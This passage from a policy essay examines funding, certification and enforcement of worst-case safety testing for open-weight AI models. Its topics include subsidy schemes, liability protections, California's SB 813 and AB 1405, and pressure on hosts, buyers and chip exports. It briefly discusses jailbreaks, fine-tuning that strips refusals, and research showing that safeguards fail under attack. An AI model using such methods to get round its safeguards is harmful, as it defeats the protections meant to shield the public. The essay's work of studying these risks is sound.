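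A worst-case evaluation costs more because the testers have to train the model as well as run it. The best public indication of how much is the seven-figure computing budget ($1m to $10m) that OpenAI assumed an attacker would have. This is not what OpenAI spent on the study, and it excludes staff costs.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100m a year for all its work. The 37 model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed came out over 16 months, or about 28 a year. Spending $1m on computing for each would take $28m a year, more than a quarter of that budget, and spending $5m on each would take $140m. If CAISI spent $5m on each of the five most worrying families and $100,000 on each of the other 23, the total would be $27.3m. These totals only illustrate scale, because none of the figures above is the price of a complete worst-case evaluation.

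Time is easier to pin down. CAISI needed about three weeks for GLM-5.2, and the federal review allows up to 30 days.

Someone also has to supply the computers for these tests. OpenAI used its own training systems to test gpt-oss. A small evaluator might have to borrow the developer's, which would let the developer see which tests it was running and perhaps control how long it could run them. Public computing time would avoid this, and it could be among the most useful things for a government to subsidise, particularly for university developers, who may lack the hardware to run a worst-case test on their own models.

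### Testing without the developer's consent

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which anyone could download and test without the company's help. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the May update and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI reported that the DeepSeek models trailed the American models in performance, cost, security and adoption.

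This kind of testing solves the participation problem because the developer can't refuse. A tester can also see how widely a model has spread before deciding how much effort to put into testing it. CAISI found, for example, that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 in the first month after release.

But DeepSeek had published R1 in January 2025, eight months before the evaluation came out. If CAISI had found that R1 could help someone make a biological weapon, it could only have warned hosts, customers and defenders. To prevent the harm, an evaluator needs the weights before the public gets them, which requires the developer's cooperation. An open-weight developer gives up less than a closed one would by sharing its weights early, because it is about to publish them anyway.

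### Four ways to pay

A government could test models itself for free, give developers vouchers to spend on private evaluators, pay part of each developer's bill, or charge the industry a levy. These options differ in who would take part and who would control the test.

| Way of paying | Who joins | Who would have tested anyway | Who chooses the evaluator | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
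| Free government testing | Developers that trust the government and can afford the delay | Gets a free test and may cut its own | The government | The government knows at once |
| Vouchers | Much the same, plus some that distrust the government | Gets a free test | The developer, unless the scheme assigns one | The government may not know unless the evaluator must report |
| Cost-sharing | Developers that already see some value in testing | Saves part of its bill | Usually the developer | As with vouchers |
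| Industry levy | Those the law can make pay, if the levy funds free tests | Helps to pay for everyone's tests | Whoever runs the fund | Depends on the rules of the fund |

Suppose there are ten developers and a test that costs $2m. Five of them value the test at more than $2m, perhaps because their customers insist on it, so they would pay for it themselves. Three value it at $1.2m and two at $0.2m.

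Suppose a test costs $2m per developer, and five out of ten developers would take it without a subsidy. If the government pays the full cost, all ten take it, and the public spends $20m for five extra tests, or $4m each. If the government pays half, eight take it, and the public spends $8m for three extra tests, or about $2.7m each. Cost-sharing is cheaper per extra test, but it misses the two developers that care least about testing, and their models may be the ones that most need it.

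A levy only raises money, so it has to be combined with one of the other methods. If the law charges all ten developers $2m whether or not they take a test, and the tests are then free, the whole group takes part at no cost to taxpayers. If the two reluctant developers are abroad and ignore the levy, the other eight have to pay $2.5m each to cover all ten tests. If only developers that take the test have to pay, the levy is the same as charging the full price, and only five will join.

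The example leaves out the cost of delay, which none of the four covers. If a developer's $6m compliance cost includes $4m in revenue lost while it waits, a free test still leaves it with a $4m loss. Some open-weight developers lose much less than that. A scheme would probably be easier to join if it let developers sell access during the wait, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

If developers can take their vouchers elsewhere, an evaluator that wants repeat business has reason to be lenient. Khan raises the same problem with auditors paid by the companies they audit, and suggests rotating the auditors or having someone independent choose them. A voucher scheme could let the developer reject one evaluator from a list and have the regulator pick from the rest. The scheme should also pay for a completed test whatever the result, at a rate that covers a serious attempt to alter the model.

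The consequences of a bad result affect which developers take part. If failing a test means a permanent ban, a developer with doubts about its model will stay out. If failing has no consequences, the public may pay for a test that finds a danger, only for the developer to release the model anyway. As a compromise, the developer could agree before the test to let the evaluator report serious findings to the regulator, and to keep the weights private for a fixed period while it tries to fix the problem. The developer would then submit the model for a second test. Some developers would still refuse, because a bad result could also be used against them in court.

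### Evaluators that are late or have interests of their own

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan objects that this deadline rule would constrain developers least when CAISI is busiest.

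If CAISI could finish three evaluations in 30 days and developers submitted five models, two could be released without a finished test. A developer that expected a bad result might submit its model in a busy month. An unfinished test is a bigger problem for open models, because nobody can recall the copies if a late test finds a fault. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which seems especially sensible for open releases. The extension would need a firm end date, or an underfunded agency could hold up a release indefinitely.

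Khan also asks why OpenAI wants a network of private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers. A government team could test so few developers' models itself, and might be quicker to set up and more independent. Private assessors make more sense when there is too much work for the government, as with the American programme that uses them to check cloud services. Khan's argument is weaker if the scheme includes open-weight developers, who released 37 model families in 16 months. A government team might still manage if only the few most worrying models get the full test and private evaluators do the lighter work.

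A government evaluator has interests of its own. CAISI called Chinese models "adversary AI" in its report on DeepSeek, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). CAISI's listed duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its measurements may well be right, and anyone can check them against the public weights. But Moonshot or Z.ai would have good reason not to send it an unreleased model. They might be more willing to use an evaluator in a third country, or one that several governments had agreed on.

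Industry can influence a government evaluator too. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop some of its methods with the companies it evaluates. It would also have to hire people from those companies, because few others have the expertise. Khan recommends publishing the methods, leaving final decisions to the public body, and barring staff from cases involving their former employers. Subsidised testing makes these safeguards more important, because the public would be paying for a result that developers will advertise.

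### Should the public pay at all?

One objection to public funding is that a company about to publish something dangerous already owes the public a proper test. Car companies pay for their own crash tests, and few people would want taxpayers to cover them just because a company might otherwise sell untested cars. A subsidy also makes risky models cheaper to release, so it could lead to more of them.

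The objection to public funding is convincing for the largest developers. Alibaba, Google and Meta can afford a test costing a few million dollars, and a government that can require them to run one has little reason to pay for it. The objection is much weaker for a university or a small laboratory, although a lack of money should not exempt a small developer with a very capable model from the test.

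Some of the cost also falls more naturally on the public than on any one developer. Better safeguards and better ways of simulating attackers benefit every developer, and only governments can supply classified knowledge of weapons. The public could reasonably pay for evaluation methods, shared computing and checks on developers' results, while large developers pay for the tests of their own models. A levy could cover both, much as American drug companies pay fees towards the review of new medicines.

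A government can pay for an evaluation and still hold the developer to its other obligations, including liability if the developer ignores the result.

The objection is weakest where the government cannot enforce the duty to test. If a developer abroad is required to test its model but won't pay for it, the government can either fund a test before release, with the developer's agreement, or test the weights after release.

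## What can certification offer, and what can it guarantee?

Suppose an open-weight developer agrees to a worst-case evaluation and its model does well. A hospital choosing between models, or a judge hearing a lawsuit, can't easily tell whether the evaluation was any good. In certification, an authorised body checks that a developer or model meets a published standard, so that others can rely on its finding instead of repeating the work. A government can also encourage developers to apply by rewarding those that are certified, for example with protection in court or an advantage in winning public contracts.

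Open weights limit both what certification can guarantee and what it can offer developers. People may run an altered copy instead of the model that the certifier examined, and protection from lawsuits is worth little to a developer that nobody is likely to sue.

### Certifying a company, a set of weights or a product

A certifier could examine how a developer works, what a particular model does, or how a finished product behaves in use. A hobbyist could then remove the model's refusals and republish it.

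| What the certifier examines | Example of a finding | After the hobbyist's change |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's process | The company tests each model as an attacker would, and its safety staff can stop a release | Still true of the company, but tells a buyer little about the altered copy |
| The weights as published | The model refuses 95% of harmful requests | False of the altered copy |
| The weights under attack | A skilled team with $1m could not push the model past an agreed limit in biology | Probably still true, if the hobbyist had less money and skill than the team |
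| A deployed product | A hospital's assistant filters requests and keeps logs | Still true, unless the hospital switches to the altered copy |

A finding about the weights as published can still be useful to a company about to offer a model to customers. In a 2025 test, CAISI used common jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. But these figures don't apply to a copy whose refusals someone has trained away.

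The certifier can at least identify the file it examined by publishing a hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if even one weight changes. A derivative will have a different hash, so users can see that the certificate doesn't cover it. Excluding derivatives is the right default, but it also excludes harmless ones, such as a compressed copy that a clinic needs for its older computers. Someone would have to pay to certify those separately or decide which changes don't require a new certificate.

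A finding about how the weights hold up under attack is the only one in the table that covers derivatives nobody has made yet. It is also the most expensive to produce, and it depends on safeguards that last.

### Which protections last

Developers have often overestimated how long their safeguards last. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues re-tested published safeguards that were supposed to survive hostile fine-tuning. Small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the order of the training examples, could defeat them, and an attacker might make such a change unintentionally. Qi and colleagues recommended that researchers limit their claims to the specific attacks they had tested, which is good advice for certifiers too.

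The best results so far come from removing dangerous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. The best safeguards added after training last only several hundred steps in independent tests, as noted earlier.

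A certifier should be careful about generalising from this, because the models were small and the subject was biology. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so the method can't fix a model that is already trained. Filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, and even O'Brien and colleagues' own models could use dangerous information when a search tool supplied it.

A certifier could honestly state that a named team, with a stated budget and stated methods, failed to make a particular set of model weights dangerous in biology by a certain date. The certificate would need an expiry date, because fine-tuning methods improve and people will connect old models to new tools. But expiry does less for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't switch the open model off. Hosts and customers learn that they should stop relying on it, but anyone who wants to misuse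 it can continue to do so.

### What protection from lawsuits is worth

Governments can offer certified developers several kinds of legal protection. Immunity blocks a victim's claim altogether. A presumption of care makes a court assume that the developer was careful until the victim produces evidence that it wasn't. A liability cap limits how much the developer can owe.

If *H* is the harm for which a developer would have to pay if victims could prove everything, *q* is the share they can actually prove, and *r* is the share of those payments that the protection removes, then the protection is worth

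$$V = r\,q\,H$$

Suppose *H* is $100m. Victims can prove half of it against a closed developer but only a twentieth against an open-weight developer, and certification costs either of them $6m. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore any harm that certification prevents.)

| Protection | Share of payments removed | Worth to the closed developer | Worth to the open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
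| Immunity | All | $50m | $5m |
| Presumption of care | Half | $25m | $2.5m |
| A court may consider the certificate | A tenth | $5m | $0.5m |

The closed developer would apply for immunity or a presumption, but the open-weight developer wouldn't apply at all, because even total immunity, the most a legislature could offer, is worth less to it than the $6m. Most of the benefit would go to closed developers, at the expense of victims who could otherwise have won their cases.

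A liability cap has the same weakness. With a 1% chance of a $1bn accident, a $100m cap saves a developer $9m on average if victims always trace the harm to it, but only $0.45m if they do so one time in twenty. A developer with only $100m saves nothing, because it could never have paid more than that.

The formula leaves out some reasons a developer might value protection more. Defending a lawsuit is expensive even if the developer wins, and a small company's investors may worry about a single ruinous judgment. Protection would also become more valuable if tracing improved. A government could make a durable watermark a condition of protection, so that developers would have less to fear from making their own models traceable. However, no watermark yet survives alteration well.

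The value of cheaper insurance to the developer also depends on *q*, so cheaper insurance for the businesses that use models is more promising. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI system knows whom to sue, so the hospital's insurer has good reason to care which model the hospital runs. If the insurer charged each of 1,000 hospitals $20,000 less a year for using a certified model, the certificate would save them $20m a year in total. The developer could earn some of that by selling hosting or support, but not from a hospital that only downloads the weights.

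### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California came close to offering these protections with SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 as a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. Later versions of the bill offered less protection.

| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the certifiers or auditors | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The state's attorney general | Certification is a defence unless the misconduct was intentional |
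| May 2025 | The attorney general | Courts presume that the developer took reasonable care, but a victim can rebut this |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | No protection listed |
| Final law, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, set out the case against immunity. With immunity, a company could notice serious safety problems in its certified self-driving vehicles and put them on the road anyway, and the family of a pedestrian they killed could not sue. Companies would also have little reason to look for new risks after certification. The committee got the defence changed to a presumption, and the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) confirms that the May version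 included it. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption was gone by the time the bill proposed a new state commission.

Even if the presumption had survived, it would have suited open-weight developers badly. It applied if "the artificial intelligence model" in question was certified when the victim was injured. In the clinic example, the extortionist used the hobbyist's derivative, which nobody had certified, so the original developer might have lost its protection in the kind of case it worries about. Because the certificate had to be current at the time of the injury, an open-weight developer would also have had to keep renewing it for as long as people used copies of the model, whereas a closed developer can retire a model when its certificate expires.

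The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a list of approved assessors, called independent verification organisations, rather than a certificate for models. By January 2028 the agency must set criteria for approving them, including technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. Assessors may charge those companies market rates, but payment can't depend on the result. Nobody has to hire one, and the state doesn't endorse any model they assess. The Office of Senator McNerney describes the framework as voluntary and effective from 1 January, although the agency has another year after that to write the criteria.

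In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, it is relevant that an audit was performed to one of the agency's standards, but this doesn't shift the burden of proof or limit damages. The clause may change very little, because the Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. It also applies whether or not the developer passed the audit, so a victim might well use a bad audit against the developer.

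The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state AI laws. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't assess its own work or assign someone who helped run the audited part of the company within the past 12 months. Its report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything the auditor couldn't examine. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5m to $10m a year to run.

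The law requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited, but doesn't require anyone to publish it. A developer could therefore advertise a good report and keep a bad one to itself, at least until a court ordered disclosure.

Open-weight developers can use both laws, because neither final text mentions open weights or limits audits to American companies. An ordinary audit under AB 1405 may be of limited use, though, since it checks controls that state law requires, and a developer below SB 53's compute threshold has few of those. An independent verification organisation can assess a model's risks directly, but the agency's criteria must cover how well the organisation does this for a model "in operation". That phrase fits a service that one company runs. For a model that thousands of strangers run, the agency would need to decide whether the phrase includes altered copies,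 and it could do a lot of good by saying that it does.

Other proposals would make audits compulsory for large developers. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit, while the June draft of the Great American AI Act required verification twice a year by a federally licensed organisation. Under such a rule, developers that the law can reach would need an audit even if its benefits to them did not cover its cost.

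### Dean Ball's proposal for private regulators

Early versions of SB 813 resemble the plan in Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose one, submit to an audit about once a year, and in return become immune from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. They would lose this protection if they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

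Ball would certify companies, whereas California's amended 2025 bill would have certified individual models. His approach avoids the problem with derivatives, because the protection would depend on the developer's conduct, whatever someone later did to the weights. But if auditors mostly checked procedures, a developer could get immunity for a model that was dangerous once altered. An open-weight developer should also have to pass a worst-case evaluation of each major release.

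He also suggests that immunity could stop above some level of harm, such as $500m in damage, and give way to a presumption of care or no protection at all. This is the reverse of a liability cap, which protects the developer most when the harm is greatest. It seems better for catastrophic risks, since it leaves the developer with a reason to worry about the worst outcomes. For an open-weight developer, the strength of that reason depends on how likely someone is to trace the harm.

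Part of Ball's case is that people can't sue a phone company just because a fraudster used its lines. The comparison is weaker for open weights, because the developer can't cut off someone who has downloaded the model the way a phone company can disconnect a fraudster.

### Rewards that don't depend on being sued

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a different reward, an antitrust exemption for companies that agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, provided each model first passes an independent risk evaluation. The leading American AI companies want such an exemption from Congress so that they can cooperate against security threats, including rivals who copy their models by training on the outputs.

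This trade is attractive because the exemption has the same value however hard it is to trace harm. But the trade is aimed mainly at companies that keep their best models closed, and its main purpose is to help American open models compete with Chinese ones. Moonshot and Z.ai have little use for an American antitrust exemption. The plan would therefore produce more tested open models but might not bring in the developers that already publish untested ones.

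The schedule could also put pressure on the evaluation. If a company kept its exemption after a model failed, it could avoid opening anything valuable by submitting models likely to fail. If it lost the exemption, both the company and a government keen to compete with China would want the evaluator to pass the model. The Manhattan Institute accepts that the range of suitable models is narrow, since they must be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe to publish, and not so revealing that they help rivals copy the developer's best work.

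Tax credits and public contracts also avoid the problem of tracing. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes a group of such rewards, partly because he sees little political appetite in the United States for mandates:

- a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the American credit for developing drugs for rare diseases;
- a credit for customers who use certified AI services, which might be worth 10% of what they pay per token;
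- priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for developers that lead on safety;
- a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, and a public ranking of safety achievements.

The research credit would pay for work that benefits every developer, such as more durable safeguards. Arbel argues that rich companies need it too, because it would change how they divide their money. By his account, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of its computing power and gave it 1% to 2%. He acknowledges that companies could relabel ordinary research as safety research, but thinks it would be irrational to build elaborate schemes for such a modest subsidy. Relabelling doesn't have to be elaborate, though, so the credit would need careful auditing. It would also do little for a foreign developer that pays no American tax.

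The customer credit works poorly for open weights, because a 10% credit on a free download is worth nothing. Customers who pay a host to run an open model would save something, but much less than customers of a closed model. On the AISI test runs described earlier, the credit would be worth $8.50 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The credit would make certified closed models relatively cheaper, which its supporters may not intend. A fixed credit per certified installation would be fairer.

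A preference in public contracts could be worth far more than legal protection to a developer that sells to governments. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares four approaches, drawing on seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. The study is mainly about how AI companies protect their systems, but its ratings of likely compliance are relevant here. It rates compliance as high under mandatory government standards, medium if companies need authorisation to sell to the federal government, medium-low under certification run by industry, and low under self-regulation. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

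They also found that voluntary schemes have a reason to keep their standards low. If the requirements for federal contracts are too strict, companies can give up the contracts, and an industry body has even less to offer them. Open weights create a further gap because an agency can download a model and hire a contractor to run it. The contractor then needs the authorisation, and the developer may never apply. A government could require contractors to use only models with certified weights, which would at least give the developer's business partners a reason to ask for the certificate.

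### Getting only the safe developers to apply

Rewarding certification may also attract developers with dangerous models, who apply hoping that the test misses the problem. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, analyse how a regulator could design a scheme that only compliant companies find worth joining.

In their model, a company pays a fee *C* to enter a market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence $\pi$ sets the most the company may charge for its service, depending on its test results *Z*. A company knows how its system tends to perform, but the regulator sees only a limited sample of results. The scheme works if

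$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\pi(Z)] \le C \ \text{ for every non-compliant company}$$

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\pi(Z)] > C \ \text{ for every compliant company}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\pi(Z)]$ is what the company expects to earn on average from a licence. Singh and colleagues call the first condition obedience and the second feasibility. Non-compliant companies can't expect to recover the fee, so they stay away without the regulator having to catch them.

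A simplified version could apply to certificates. Suppose a certificate is worth $8m to any developer that gets one, and that safe models pass the test 90% of the time and dangerous ones 20%. Before any fee, a developer with a safe model expects to gain $7.2m by applying, and one with a dangerous model expects $1.6m. A $2m application fee would attract the developer with the safe model and deter the other.

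Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can't always find such a scheme. Suppose the rules require a score of at least 75% in both biology safety and hacking safety. One model scores 100% and 60%, and another scores 60% and 100%, so both fail. A company that runs them as a service and sends each request to one of them at random will average 80% on both, and pass. The regulator can't solve this by adjusting fees and licences, because an honest company whose results look the same as the mixture would expect to earn the average of what the two failing models would earn. A fee that neither failing model could recover would therefore also be too high for the honest company to recover.

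In general, a perfect scheme exists only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant, subject to a technical condition about borderline cases. Checklists often fail this requirement because failing any one item makes a company non-compliant. The regulator can refuse everything that resembles a mixture, but this also excludes some companies that meet the standard.

This trick doesn't work with open weights, because the regulator can download both models and test each separately. Singh and colleagues assume it can only send requests to a service. But they also assume the regulator controls how much a company may charge. A developer that gives its weights away has no reason to care about a price limit, and its model can circulate even if the developer stays out of the scheme.

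The scheme also requires the certificate to be valuable. If it is worth only $0.5m, as in the last row of the liability table, the fee would have to be between $0.1m and $0.45m to separate the two developers. A $2m test would cost far more than that, so someone else would have to pay for it. The developer also has to know roughly how its model would do on the test. A developer that has never tested an altered copy of its model may apply in good faith with a dangerous one.

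### Whether certificates would deserve trust

The Voluntary Protection Programs, an American workplace safety scheme, show what a voluntary certificate can do and how hard its effects are to measure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) gives workplaces with good safety systems a flag, lists them on its website and drops them from its routine inspections. Arbel cites injury rates about 50% below industry averages at participating sites as a sign that recognition works.

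The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. OSHA normally requires a site to have below-average injury rates before it can earn the top award, so participants would look safer even if the scheme had no effect. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that OSHA's controls did not ensure that only qualified sites took part, and that OSHA had not properly assessed whether the scheme worked.

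An AI certifier would have less evidence to work with than OSHA does. OSHA can count injuries at a factory, inspect it again and withdraw its recognition, and the employer can still fix the machines. Nobody can reliably count the injuries a published model causes, and withdrawing its certificate would not fix the copies people have already downloaded.

Certifiers may also be too lenient. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that competing certifiers could lower their standards to win business. It also pointed out that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier. California's final rule against payment by result removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but a certifier may still fear losing a client.

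Suppose a certifier expects to earn $2.5m from a developer over five years and will lose all of that if it fails the developer's model. If it passes a dangerous model and the regulator finds out, it will lose its approval and $20m of other business. The certifier has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of discovery is above 12.5%. Waiting for accidents won't make discovery that likely, because someone would first have to trace an accident to the model. But a regulator can download certified open weights and repeat the test on, say, one model in five. This is cheaper and simpler than checking the certifier of a closed model.

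Qualified certifiers may be hard to find at first. Industry groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final law, licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically satisfy most of the requirements for independence and reporting. They probably know a lot about checking a company's procedures, but an accounting licence doesn't show that someone can fine-tune a model as an attacker would.

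A shortage of certifiers would push up prices, which large companies can more easily afford. A $2m certificate would equal nearly 5% of Z.ai's 2024 revenue, but only 0.002% of the revenue of a company that earns $100bn a year. If hospitals and public bodies bought only certified models, a small developer could lose customers to a larger one even if its model were equally safe. SB 813 offers some relief by directing the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already had for similar rules. This helps companies that already pay for audits elsewhere, but probably not a university releasing its first large model.

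## What can be done about developers who decline?

A developer that turns down every subsidy, certificate and tax credit can still release its model. It can publish from a country that doesn't require a test, use a host that doesn't ask for one, or keep the model below the size at which a law applies.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are based in China, so they can stay outside an American scheme by doing nothing. An American company would have to move its engineers and find computers abroad to get outside the scheme. The EU's AI Act would still apply if it offered the model in Europe, because the Act covers providers wherever they are based. Moving would mostly make fines harder to collect.

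Changing hosts is much easier. Hugging Face is American, but Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, in China. A developer can also release a model without a host. Mistral published its first model in 2023 by posting a torrent link, which lets people copy a file directly from each other's computers.

Staying below a threshold can be easy too. By the usual estimate, Thinking Machines' Inkling is just above the EU AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, and training it on 40 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion would have put it just below. Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that models small enough to run on ordinary computers may avoid the Act's heaviest duties, although people can alter them as easily as larger ones.

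Rewards alone tend not to attract the developers a regulator worries about most, because a developer that gives its weights away and suspects its model would fail testing has little reason to apply for a certificate. If nine developers join and a tenth publishes an equally capable model untested, anyone planning an attack can download that model.

If a regulator can't persuade a developer to participate, it can put pressure on the companies that distribute, run or buy the developer's model, or restrict the developer's access to training chips.

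| Point of pressure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | People who download from large public sites | People who already have copies, or who use foreign sites and torrents | Researchers and small firms lose the model and perhaps its derivatives |
| Cloud services | Businesses that pay someone else to run the model | People with their own machines | Higher prices, or the work of switching models |
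| Business customers | Developers that sell hosting or support | Developers with nothing to sell, and anyone misusing a free copy | Checks on each model before buying |
| Public procurement | Developers and suppliers that want government contracts | Everyone else | Agencies lose some cheap models and have to find out what their software contains |
| Export controls on chips | Developers that need restricted chips | Anyone running a model that is already public | Licences and delays for data centres in other countries |

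### Repositories and cloud services

MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail a safety assessment, and he argues that such a ban could be enforced, despite the common objection that it couldn't. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that bad actors abroad would simply download the weights. MacCarthy replies that they would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A banned model might survive somewhere like the dark web, but ordinary companies would avoid it.

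He is probably right about ordinary companies. The Manhattan Institute notes that any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, can offer Chinese open models to its customers. If American hosts stopped offering these models, most of their customers would presumably choose another model.

A ban on cloud hosting would hinder everyone else more when the model is larger. At four bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model's weights take up about 500 gigabytes, which requires at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An eight-billion-parameter model needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. The ban would therefore be most effective against the large models that frontier rules are about. But it would work less well at general cloud companies, which may not know what their customers run.

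A repository would also have to decide what to do about the banned model's derivatives. A model as popular as Qwen would have about 150,000. At the accuracy Xu and colleagues reported, their method of tracing which model another was built from would miss about 9,000 of these, plus any whose uploaders had hidden the parent model. A repository relying on it would probably also remove some unrelated models.

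Besides removing a model, hosts can identify customers, watch for misuse and close accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models and argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to act against misuse. That approach keeps the model available to lawful users but does not affect copies that people run themselves.

### Customers and public buyers

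Businesses could refuse to buy from a developer that won't accept an evaluation. Many customers are at stake. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The figure probably overstates their share of all business use, because many large customers of closed models buy directly from the developer.

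Some of these customers also worry about losing access to a model. In June the American government made Anthropic suspend its newest models through an unpublished letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use them. President Macron warned at that month's G7 summit that this kind of power would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. As the National Law Review points out, nobody in Washington can switch off a model that a company has downloaded, though using a Chinese model can create legal risks for a company subject to American export controls. Because a French bank could lose access to a tested model overnight, it might reasonably prefer an untested one that it can keep.

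Customers also have influence only over developers that sell them something. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving away the weights and selling products and services around them. Alibaba loses revenue when a customer leaves its cloud service, but it loses no direct revenue when a company stops running a free copy of Qwen on Amazon's servers.

Governments are large customers, and the CHINA FIREWALL Act would use their buying power. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced it as H.R. 10670 on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk reports that it would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill went to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

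The ban gives developers no reason to accept an evaluation, though it may make sense as a defence against espionage. Moonshot could not escape it by passing a test, and an American developer that refused every test could still sell to the government. A rule that agencies may buy only evaluated models would give both companies a reason to take part. The ban would also be awkward to apply, because many large American open models are adaptations of Chinese ones and model cards often omit a model's origins.

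A milder bill that advanced in Congress in early September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Like the FIREWALL Act, it would have to become law before January or start again. One reason to promote American models, according to an article on the legal site Just Security, is that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would lead more of the world to adopt Chinese models.

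Publicity helps careful buyers, but when a public finding shows that a model is good at hacking and refuses nothing, attackers also learn which model to download. A rule could also require businesses to tell customers which model their product uses. This would put little burden on lawful users and might embarrass a business that relied on an untested model, but a fraud ring would ignore the rule.

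### American export controls

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once anyone can download its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. He begins with the June letter to Anthropic. The company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. Export controls are powerful while the developer still runs the model, but if Anthropic had already published the weights, it couldn't have cut off access.

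The United States has never had a general export control on open weights. A rule from January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but left out open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. The Commerce Department soon said it would not enforce the wider rule. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, signalled that the government opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed the control on closed weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

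Another article on Just Security argues that controlling open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. It adds that such controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

Restricting access to chips is more practical, and the November rule tightens the restrictions. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre if they have reason to know that the centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips based on their published speed. Linked data centres count as one, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote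 Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between buildings.

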